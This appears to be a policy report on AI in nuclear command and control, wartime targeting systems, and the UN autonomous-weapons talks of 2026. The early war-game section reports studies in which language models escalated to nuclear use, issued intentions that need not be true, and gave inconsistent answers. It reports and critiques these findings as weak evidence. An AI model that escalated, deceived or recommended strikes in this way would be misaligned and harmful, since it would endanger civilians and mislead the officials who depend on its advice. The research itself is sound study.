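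Campaigners have made more use of a study by Kenneth Payne, a professor of defence studies at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, but the announcement did not have to be true.

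In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side crossed the threshold that Payne labels tactical nuclear use, and 76 per cent reached the level of threatening a strategic attack. A nuclear move led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to simulate accidents.

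The 95 per cent figure has spread in misleading forms. Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026), which the anti-nuclear group Nukewatch reposted, makes it sound like a share of decisions, but it is a share of games. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to threats instead of use. Payne's paper gives 95 per cent for both threats and use. The figure for use may be too high, because it covers every option at or above a certain point on the scale, including one that was only a threat of strategic attack. A game could therefore count without anyone firing a nuclear weapon.

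A larger study found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems for the US government. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

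Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they count. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include at least one nuclear strike. The rest probably comes from the set-up, since Payne's models were trying to beat an opponent over many turns, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation.

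A model's answer can also depend heavily on the language of the question. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models whether a nuclear-armed country should destroy an opponent that could not retaliate. In a scenario where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of language. Touchent designed the game so that launching always guaranteed victory, and presented it as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. The launch rates are therefore weak evidence of what the models would recommend in a real crisis, but the effect of language suggests that testing a model only in English may give misleading results.

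All of this is weak evidence about real NC3. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial" and writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His models played national leaders, but AI in NC3 mostly supports the steps before a leader's decision, and much of that software is not a language model. The games also left out the officials who would question or ignore a recommendation.

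Panda and Reddie (2026), two specialists in war games, object to the method itself in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They argue that war games exist to study human judgement, so games between models provide information only about the models. They find the escalation unsurprising because the models learned from a literature full of threats and deterrence theory, with much less about ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data.

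The models' inconsistency gives campaigners a stronger argument. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Models also chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies. The study had no human comparison group, and experts might disagree with one another just as often. But a model that gives different answers to an identical question is a poor basis for a decision about nuclear weapons, even if it usually recommends restraint.

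### Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Of the evidence campaigners cite, only reports from recent wars cover military AI in actual use. The best-known examples from Gaza are Gospel and Lavender, two decision-support systems Israel used for targeting. In April 2024 the Israeli–Palestinian magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with anonymous intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about twenty seconds on each target and that roughly one identification in ten was wrong. If both the total and the error rate were right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

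The Israeli military denied using Lavender as a list of people to attack and described it as a database that analysts use to cross-check intelligence. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, say the claim that officers had only seconds to decide is "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, much of the blame would shift from the software to the people who set the rules, but the harm would be no smaller. A 10 per cent error rate applied to thousands of names makes hundreds of mistakes almost certain.

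Stop Killer Robots told the UN in 2024 that reports from Gaza had shown the "devastating and unacceptable harm" that using AI to speed up violence can cause. It then called for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Reporters have established that Israel used AI to help find targets on a large scale, but they have not established how many of the dead would have survived if analysts had worked without it.

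In its August 2026 paper, Stop Killer Robots cites Ukraine as an example of autonomous weapons reaching the battlefield, and puts Gaza and Iran under the separate heading of "military AI more broadly". Ukraine has both kinds of system. Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva are decision-support systems that combine battlefield reports and recommend actions to soldiers. Some Ukrainian drones can finish an attack after losing their radio link, but video of the explosion seldom shows whether a pilot had already picked the target. Outsiders therefore often have to rely on what manufacturers and soldiers say.

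The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 put decision support at the centre of the debate. Kahn and colleagues report that the American military used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, to pass target information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They also cite an earlier exercise in which a twenty-person army unit using this approach matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one every minute and a half, although many people work on targets at once and may have prepared some long before.

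One American strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek reports that US officials have variously blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

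Each explanation implies a different failure. Outdated intelligence could have led analysts with paper maps to the same building, and better image recognition would not have helped if nobody supplied a recent image. If officers ignored warnings, they had the information they needed and failed to act on it. Over-reliance on AI would support the campaigners most clearly, particularly if the pace of the attacks left too little time to check each target. To distinguish between these explanations, investigators would need to publish when analysts last reviewed the target, what Maven displayed and how long the approving officer had to look at it. Computer Weekly nevertheless wrote that AI had "made possible" attacks that reportedly killed 1,000 civilians in the first few days, a claim that goes well beyond the public evidence.

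## What campaigners ask for in nuclear command and control

Campaigners agree that no computer should ever order a nuclear launch, but they disagree about how much of the rest of the nuclear system may use AI, and about whether to focus on regulating the software or getting rid of the weapons. Their demands range from a promise that humans will make the final launch decision, which would require governments to give up almost nothing, to the abolition of every nuclear arsenal. These demands can be ranked only roughly from weak to strong, since a government might give up AI targeting more readily than answer foreigners' questions about its software.

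### From a human decision to abolition

The mildest demand, which all the main groups support, is that a human must decide on a launch. It applies to the last stages of NC3, which are the leader's decision and the transmission of the order. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) asks the five nuclear-armed members of the NPT to make this promise jointly. The institute wrote the framework with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, after three years of unofficial talks between experts from the five countries. It considers a joint promise achievable because all five have already made similar statements alone or in small groups. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Presidents Biden and Xi could agree on the point so easily in 2024 because neither would ever have considered giving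 up the decision.

Some campaigners go further and want the warning system physically separated from the means of launch. Kimball wants AI that assists with early warning to "remain physically disconnected from nuclear launch authority". The Future of Life Institute would put an "air gap" between the launch command and both early warning and decision support. With an air gap, no cable or radio link joins two networks, so a fault or a hacker in the warning network cannot send a launch order. It does not protect against a false warning that a person believes and acts on.

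Kimball also wants "firebreaks", automatic checks that stop a command system from taking any step towards nuclear use until a human approves it. One reason is that the Pentagon plans to integrate the command networks of conventional and nuclear forces, and he fears that badly configured conventional software could then cause the accidental use of a nuclear weapon.

Kimball would ban AI-assisted software from choosing targets, both for war plans and during a nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, accepts AI as a support tool in planning and targeting, provided that humans keep control and nobody targets civilians. The case for a ban is stronger in wartime, because adaptive targeting could produce options faster than anyone could examine them, whereas planners in peacetime have months to check a target list. Kimball does not define the software he would ban. Planners have long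 used computers to calculate damage expectancy, so a treaty would have to settle whether a program that ranks targets by a fixed formula counts as AI.

The groups differ most over AI's role in the advice that reaches leaders. The Future of Life Institute would allow AI in warning and decision support if human operators can understand how it reached its results. If the AI works with probabilities, the institute wants another source of information for comparison. It also suggests research on running several algorithms trained on different data to do the same job, so that they are less likely to make the same mistake. IPPNW would allow none of this. Its *Nuclear Weapons and AI* says that all nine nuclear-armed states "must not integrate AI into nuclear weapons command and control systems". Read literally, this forbids a filter for false missile tracks as well as a chatbot that briefs the president.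 But IPPNW warns of "self-taught machines" deciding in an instant whether to launch, which would require a far more automatic system than the one American officials describe.

For the communications stage, the Future of Life Institute proposes that the five governments promise not to use AI against one another's NC3, whether by hacking the networks, feeding them false data about the readiness of nuclear forces, or spreading "poisoned" datasets that corrupt an opponent's software. Each government would gain from the others' restraint, but catching a violator would be hard.

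Regular reporting would cover every stage. Building on a UN resolution of December 2025, Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to tell a standing group of government experts which AI tools they use in command and control and how they limit the risks. The Future of Life Institute would begin with national inspections and a meeting of senior military leaders every two years, and would eventually create an intergovernmental agency to recommend standards and common tests. If governments objected, the agency could start with joint training alone. The institute concedes that demanding transparency about such secret algorithms may be "utopian". An expert body would also need a standard to measure the reports against. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su and Chernavskikh, 2025), published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, suggests working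 out exactly how much human control is required and drawing red lines for both the amount and the type of AI.

Kimball and Pugwash also want leaders to have more time to decide after a warning. In *The NPT at a Crossroads* (2026), three Pugwash leaders ask nuclear-armed states to lengthen their decision-making timelines, and Kimball wants these states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A government that launches on warning acts on sensor data alone. If it waited for the first explosions, a false alarm would not lead to a launch, whether AI, older software or a tired officer had caused it. But in a real attack it might lose its leaders and its silo-based missiles, and would have to rely on submarines and on whoever survived to command them.

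Abolition is the strongest demand, and ICAN concentrates on it. In July 2026 its director, Melissa Parke, was at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome, for a meeting on AI and nuclear war. When an interviewer asked what leaders could do within a year to make the world safer, she named one practical step, joining the TPNW (Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales, *Nuclear weapons and AI demand a new way of thinking*). Her colleagues Sanders-Zakre and Shelden (2026) give the United States the same advice in *One Year In*, which doesn't mention AI. ICAN does take the technology seriously, and Parke (2023) warned that AI makes it more likely that "next time, nobody will stop the launch". But her remedy in 2026 was the same one ICAN offered before AI became an issue.

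### Why many call a "human in the loop" insufficient

Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient". One problem is that the phrase comes from a 2012 Pentagon definition which, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, requires a human operator to select specific targets and authorise attacks on them. That definition suits a soldier with a missile launcher better than a president who has to judge whether a report is true.

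The phrase "human in the loop" used to imply a broader human role in nuclear command. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* describes people who checked and analysed warning-system reports, dealt with technical problems, and made the launch decision. Critics fear that software will take over the checking and analysis while governments keep using the same phrase.

Suppose that satellites detect heat over an enemy missile field during a conventional war:

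1. Software discards the signals it classes as fires or sunlight. Nobody sees what it threw away.
2. Another program merges the remaining signals with radar data and intelligence into a single picture with a confidence score. A disagreement between satellite and radar may now show up only as a slightly lower score.
3. Officers assess the picture. They have no time to go back to the raw data, and they know from experience that the score is usually right.
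4. A planning program ranks the possible responses, and advisers show the president the top three. Waiting may not be among them.
5. The president decides, with full legal authority and a few minutes to spare.

A person is in the loop throughout the last three steps, and the president can say no but has little basis for doing so, because everything the president sees came through the same software. The Arms Control Association's *'Skynet' Revisited* made an early version of this argument, warning that humans might keep the final authority while machines assessed the enemy's intentions and narrowed the American options. The Holy See (2026), the Catholic Church's central government, told the NPT review conference in April that the opacity of such systems may hide the basis of critical assessments.

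The minutes available depend on a simple subtraction:

time to decide = flight time − detection and assessment − sending the order and launching

In an illustrative case, a missile takes 28 minutes to arrive, detection and assessment take 8, and sending the order and launching take another 8, which leaves the president 12 minutes to decide. Software that halved the time for detection and assessment would give the president 16 minutes, and the Future of Life Institute accepts that AI could help in this way. It adds that the advantage disappears if both sides use AI to act faster, because each may then have to leave more decisions to software to keep up. An enemy can also move its missiles closer, and a flight time of 10 minutes would leave the president no time to decide, even with the faster software.

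*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that political leaders are confident in their own judgement and would not blindly follow a machine that contradicted it. This is probably true of questions such as whether a rival is bluffing. But a president has no personal opinion on whether a radar track is a missile, and has to rely on someone else's assessment. The over-trust that campaigners worry about would mostly arise among the officers and advisers who prepare the briefing. A promise that covers only the president's decision does not cover their work, although the American promise also requires a human in the loop for "informing" that decision.

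Campaigners have not agreed on a better standard. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that participants in the Castel Gandolfo meeting kept returning to the problem of defining meaningful human control when AI affects the information itself. The example suggests some minimum conditions. Officers would need access to the discarded signals and to at least one sensor whose data had not passed through the same software. The president would need to see waiting as an option and have enough time to choose it. A government could test most of these conditions in an exercise, which it cannot do with the phrase "human in the loop".

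### The military case for AI

The first argument supporters make for AI in NC3 is that it saves time. Kimball quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which predicted in 2021 that AI would automate some of the stages in which people pass data from a sensor to a weapon. General Cotton said in October 2024 that AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". If software finds the one important signal among thousands, officers can spend their few minutes on it instead of on sorting.

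Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, argues that modern machine learning could also offset human mistakes and biases in a crisis, when they are most dangerous. A program does not get frightened or tired, but Rautenbach warns that AI's own weaknesses could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning". A model may misread an unusual signal without any visible change in how it runs, which can make the error harder to spot than an officer's panic.

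The hardest argument for campaigners to dismiss is that AI could make command networks more resilient. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that AI can watch networks for intrusions, respond to attacks and predict weak points. It can also reroute messages when links fail. A president who is sure that orders will still get through after an attack has less reason to launch before the warheads land, so better communications could give the extra time that campaigners want. A complete ban such as IPPNW's would give up this benefit and leave people to defend the networks without AI against attackers who use it. Kimball's proposals would avoid both problems because he asks for limits on particular uses.

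AI also has more routine uses. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies opportunities in planning, in predicting when equipment will need repair, and in nuclear "surety", the work of keeping weapons safe, secure and under authorised control. It recommends that anyone who deploys AI put avoiding catastrophic risks first and preserve human judgement in critical decisions. The benefits of AI are easiest to accept in jobs such as predicting repairs, where people have time to discover a mistake. A wrong forecast about a worn-out pump costs money, but engineers can inspect the pump.

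Some of the military advantages look dangerous from the other side. Cotton hoped that AI would allow "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", but Kimball thinks this would worsen entanglement, the difficulty of telling conventional from nuclear actions. AI may also make it easier to find an opponent's weapons. The Future of Life Institute notes that China relies on mobile land-based launchers and that its deterrent depends on the United States not knowing where they all are. If Chinese leaders believed AI could find every launcher, they might build more missiles or use them earlier in a crisis. The proposed limits on warning and launch software would not prevent this, because the software that finds launchers is used for intelligence and surveillance.

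General Shanahan, whose warning about false confidence Kimball quotes, once ran Project Maven, so he is hardly hostile to military AI. Yet Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, insists that launch decisions remain "the sole domain of human leaders". He also objects to some uses much earlier in the process. In a passage that Kimball cites, he calls language models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for jobs such as intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions. His position is narrower than IPPNW's, since it leaves room for a single-purpose filter that engineers can test thoroughly. Language models have improved a great deal since he wrote in September 2025, so "brittle" describes them less well than it did, but "opaque" still applies because their makers cannot fully explain how they reach their answers.

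### The Nobel assemblies and the Catholic Church

Scientists and churches have taken the campaigners' case to a much wider public. The Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War met at the University of Chicago from 14 to 16 July 2025, ending on the 80th anniversary of the first nuclear test. Pugwash and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine that runs the Doomsday Clock, helped organise it. UChicago News' *Nobel laureates, other experts sound alarm* reports that the group that issued the final declaration included 13 laureates and 40 nuclear experts. The number of laureate signatories later rose to 129, according to Truthout's *Scientists Say Public Engagement and Pressure Are Key to Reducing Nuclear Risks*.

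*The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) devotes one paragraph to AI. It asks nuclear-armed states to ensure "meaningful and enhanced human control" over nuclear command, and to allow more time to check information and decide whether to use force. Because people are fallible too, it also asks that at least two people take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. This would be a significant change in the United States, where launch crews already work in pairs but the president can order a launch alone. Human control does not protect against a bad decision by the one person in control. Most of the declaration's other demands are familiar from arms control, including a continued halt to nuclear tests and talks on a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which has since expired.

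The second meeting, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, took place at Castel Gandolfo from 14 to 16 July 2026, and this time AI was the main subject. More than 200 people took part, including 30 Nobel laureates and laureate organisations, according to Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026). *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended. The American embassy to the Holy See sent an observer, and a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences also attended. Signatories of the final text, known as the Rome Declaration, include former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and Congolese doctor Denis Mukwege.

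The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), goes further than the Chicago text. It calls for an international treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It also calls on nuclear-armed states to move away from launch on warning and to conduct "fail-safe reviews" of whether AI could help someone manipulate their forces or take control of them without authority. Another demand is a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. The word "reckless" makes the proposed treaty weaker than IPPNW's firewall, because every government will describe its own use of AI as careful. Clarke reports that Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, called the declaration a useful starting point whose practical value depends on what governments and developers do next.

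The meeting drew on Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which concerns protecting the human person in the age of AI. The pope signed it on 15 May 2026 and the Vatican published it ten days later, according to the USCCB's *Pope urges humanity to build a civilization of love* (2026). It calls for a worldwide effort to regulate AI and urges governments, developers and civil society not to leave the important decisions to a technological elite. In a passage quoted by Kimball, Leo calls it a "widespread yet erroneous belief" that security requires nuclear deterrence, an objection that better warning software could not resolve.

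The church is unusual among the campaigners because the Holy See is a party to the NPT and the TPNW, so its diplomats can raise AI as representatives of a state party. The Holy See (2025) told the UN in October that AI and related technologies in nuclear command shorten the time for decisions and reduce human oversight. Six months later, at the NPT conference, it supported both risk reduction and the TPNW. The church's moral authority has also helped campaigners. Muller (2026), in *Humanity…must summon the moral courage to prevail against the danger*, recalls that when critics called IPPNW a communist tool in its early days, he read out a letter of support from John Paul II, a Polish pope known for his anti-communism, and the accusation stopped.

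### Risk reduction or abolition

Some campaigners worry that demands for human control make nuclear weapons look acceptable. In *The NPT at a Crossroads*, Cesar Jaramillo, a member of Pugwash's council, considers measures to reduce nuclear risks valuable but fears they could become "a substitute for disarmament itself" and let governments appear responsible while they keep their arsenals indefinitely. Pugwash's leaders ask for such measures in the same collection. A promise of human control particularly suits nuclear-armed governments because they can earn credit for restraint without giving up any warheads.

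The usual defence is that people alive today need protection while the weapons exist. A rough formula shows what the disagreement turns on:

total risk ≈ annual probability of nuclear war × years the weapons remain

If the annual probability is 0.2 per cent and the weapons last another 40 years, the total risk is about 8 per cent. If safeguards halved the annual probability but reassured governments into keeping the weapons for 80 years, the total would be the same. Safeguards of that strength would therefore do harm overall only if they more than doubled the remaining life of the arsenals. Nobody has shown that they would, and the nuclear-armed states are modernising their weapons anyway. The worry is more convincing for a promise that barely reduces the risk, since even a small delay to disarmament could then outweigh the benefit.

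IPPNW's leaders defend abolition with a different argument. Muller, who co-founded the organisation, told the 2026 assembly that AI would continue to merge with nuclear weapon systems and "cannot be stopped", so the only solution is to eliminate the weapons. Ruth Mitchell, who chairs its board, also argued in IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that because the process "cannot be reversed, we must eliminate nuclear weapons". This is hard to reconcile with the "permanent firewall" that IPPNW had asked NPT members to build five months earlier, because there is little point in asking for a firewall if the merger cannot be stopped.

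A more careful version of Muller's argument would focus on verification. Inspectors can count missiles, but the Future of Life Institute admits that algorithms are invisible and would be particularly difficult to check. A government could also reinstall forbidden software after the inspectors left. Abolition would be easier to verify than a firewall in this respect, but far harder to achieve, because governments that refuse to move their warning software onto a separate network are unlikely to dismantle their weapons.

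Diplomats often try to settle the matter by asking for safeguards "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". Campaigners use similar wording: IPPNW introduces its demand about AI with "As we work toward the complete abolition", and the Chicago declaration presents its practical steps as support for eventual disarmament. This wording counters the charge that its users approve of nuclear weapons, but it does not address Jaramillo's worry about how governments behave. Because it sets no date, a nuclear-armed state can accept it as easily as a campaigner can.

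Conditional approval can last for decades, as the Catholic Church's approval of nuclear deterrence did. In 1983 the American bishops accepted deterrence only as a temporary measure on the way to disarmament. According to Muller, Popes Francis and Leo have since concluded that deterrence is no longer morally acceptable, given how little progress there has been toward disarmament. The bishops had set no deadline that would have forced the church's leaders to withdraw their approval sooner.

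The Rome Declaration is meant to be stricter, asking for elimination "within an agreed and time-bound framework", but it names no date either. Its supporters also emphasise different parts. IPPNW's press release leads with abolition and omits the proposed treaty on AI, while Clarke's report for the Arms Control Association's magazine leads with that treaty and doesn't mention the demand for elimination. The published texts differ slightly too. The copy on the Bulletin's website asks for policies that "strengthen strategic stability", a phrase from deterrence theory, which the declaration rejects elsewhere. Those words are missing from the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's text as published by the Elders, a group of former leaders to which Santos and Mukwege belong.

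The two camps have worked together despite these differences. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) is a joint statement to the 2026 NPT conference signed by more than fifty people, including the executive director of IPPNW, the director of ICAN's French branch, and Kimball. They asked the treaty's five nuclear-armed members to freeze their number of strategic launchers and to begin disarmament negotiations by the end of 2026. The statement does not mention AI.

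## How states have answered on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, much longer than they have discussed AI in nuclear command. Most now say they want a treaty. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so a few military powers have been able to prevent negotiations, most recently at the review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Treaty supporters can keep working in the CCW until at least 2028 or negotiate elsewhere without those powers.

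### From the first talks to the mandate of 2023

Talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began in May 2014 with an informal meeting of experts. The CCW's parties set up a formal body in 2016, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, which affirm that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

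Campaigners hoped that the review conference of December 2021 would open treaty negotiations, but the delegates agreed only to keep talking, as Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reported. Amnesty International UK blamed Russia and the United States in particular. It compared the situation to the one that led to the landmine and cluster munition treaties, in which a powerful minority blocked a majority. Fortune (2021) reported that some observers thought the failure might be the best opportunity in years, because it gave governments a reason to negotiate elsewhere. No government opened a separate negotiation in the following five years.

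In 2023 the parties gave the expert group the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (repeated in United Nations, 2025). The last four words allowed governments that wanted a treaty to work on the same draft as those that wanted a voluntary guideline.

The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised that draft from session to session. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described an autonomous weapon as one "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the draft would require "context appropriate human judgment and control". That wording is looser than the campaigners' "meaningful human control", because the government using the weapon would usually judge what the context called for. In den Bosch said that states would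 realistically miss the 2026 deadline that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set for agreeing a binding instrument.

### The expert report of September 2026

Support for negotiating on the basis of this draft grew quickly. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from Stop Killer Robots' monitoring project Automated Decision Research, counted 46 supporting states at the end of 2025. Another 26 joined in March, partly through a statement by the African Group, and four more in September. Of these 76 states, 70 are parties to the CCW and make up about 55 per cent of its membership.

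The experts' last session ran from 31 August into the early hours of 5 September. On the final day, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that diplomats were unsure of any agreement. They did reach one, but only after Russia, the United States and others had cut provisions with wide support. Human Rights Watch lists the losses:

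- references to the design and development of the weapons
- every body of international law except humanitarian law
- ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

Someone familiar with the talks described the process to the Washington Post as "death by a thousand paper cuts". Magnus Løvold repeats the remark in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), which appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, a pro-treaty funder.

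The cuts removed much of what campaigners had argued for. An instrument that doesn't cover design and development might govern only how armies use the weapons, leaving governments free to build and stockpile them. Limiting the text to humanitarian law excludes human rights law, which matters most for policing. Deleting the reference to ethics removed the argument from dignity. The cuts also removed predictability, one of the technical conditions that Human Rights Watch considers necessary for human control.

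The report kept its description of the weapons, its statement that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control, and its restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch considered this enough to start negotiations, and the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, welcomed "positive news from Geneva", as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. Türkiye accepted the same text because it read it the opposite way. In a United Nations transcript of the closing session, its delegate insisted that the references to control created no new legal standard and that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty. The consensus therefore settled very little about what would happen in November.

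### Three plans for November

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious formal proposal. They wanted the expert group to negotiate a protocol over 25 days in three sessions during 2027 and to deliver a draft that year. Their proposal would have built on the elements agreed in September and contained no list of prohibitions.

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the CCW committee, proposed a slower plan on 23 October. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that the plan allowed fifteen days of negotiation a year for two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year deadline and urged governments to reject any mandate that did not promise a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources".

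The United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding document, which would have taken the talks to 2031. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munition treaty, replied that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. The cluster munition talks took about that long, but the participating governments had already agreed that they wanted a treaty.

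### Russia and the observers

Before the conference could consider these plans, Russia started a dispute over who could speak. On 12 and 13 November, two smaller CCW meetings on mines and explosive remnants ended without adopting their agendas. Russia would agree to proceed only if observer organisations spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted an assurance that the whole slot would end if any state complained of a breach.

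Russia's proposed restrictions on observers mainly targeted the European Union, an observer since 1995, which has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The Russian delegate accused the EU of abusing its status. But the restrictions would also have applied to the ICRC and to campaigners. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, Ireland objected that they amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers said, and the United States and Britain also criticised them.

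Russia then blocked the agenda of the review conference itself when it opened on Monday 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates got around the veto by meeting informally, Stanciuc reports, but Russia kept observers out. On the last day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of states that are not parties, according to a summary of the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Egypt has signed the convention but never ratified it, so it was not a party.

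The procedural dispute therefore both delayed and changed the negotiations. Campaigners had spent years briefing diplomats and suggesting wording, but they were outside the room while governments settled the text. Much of the public information about the final bargaining comes from delegates who spoke to journalists, and more of those delegates wanted a treaty than opposed one.

### The final night

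Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's plan for a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By mid-conference Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states on the side of a binding instrument. The text still grew weaker from Thursday onwards, as Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes:

| When | What the states would do | What they would produce |
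|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "negotiate" | a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | a "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments", mainly to clarify or codify existing law |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate | a "framework protocol", with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | negotiate | first a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
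| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus" | an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus" | an instrument |

Hardly anyone seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework to which states add protocols. The treaty's supporters made most of the later concessions, hoping to bring in Russia and the United States. Stanciuc reports that a Brazilian diplomat told Politico the supporters feared leaving with nothing. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing "negotiations" of any kind. Russia also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both terms were removed.

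The expert group now has a mandate for 2027 and 2028. JURIST reports that the group will draft the provisions and recommend whether to make them a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The group will report in 2028, and the parties will then decide by consensus.

The loss of the word "protocol" is probably the most important change. A mandate to "elaborate" can still produce a treaty, although the word sounds weaker than "negotiate". In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee "to elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, and in 2024 the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. That committee knew it was writing a convention, but governments in the CCW can spend two years arguing over each clause without knowing whether it will be binding, and a state that dislikes the result can call it a guideline.

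### Where the main governments stood

**Russia** argues that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It has also been the most consistent opponent of UN resolutions on these weapons. In 2023 its delegate said Russia would vote against the first resolution and against several of its individual paragraphs, according to a United Nations record. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia filibustered in November and did not act in good faith, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept.

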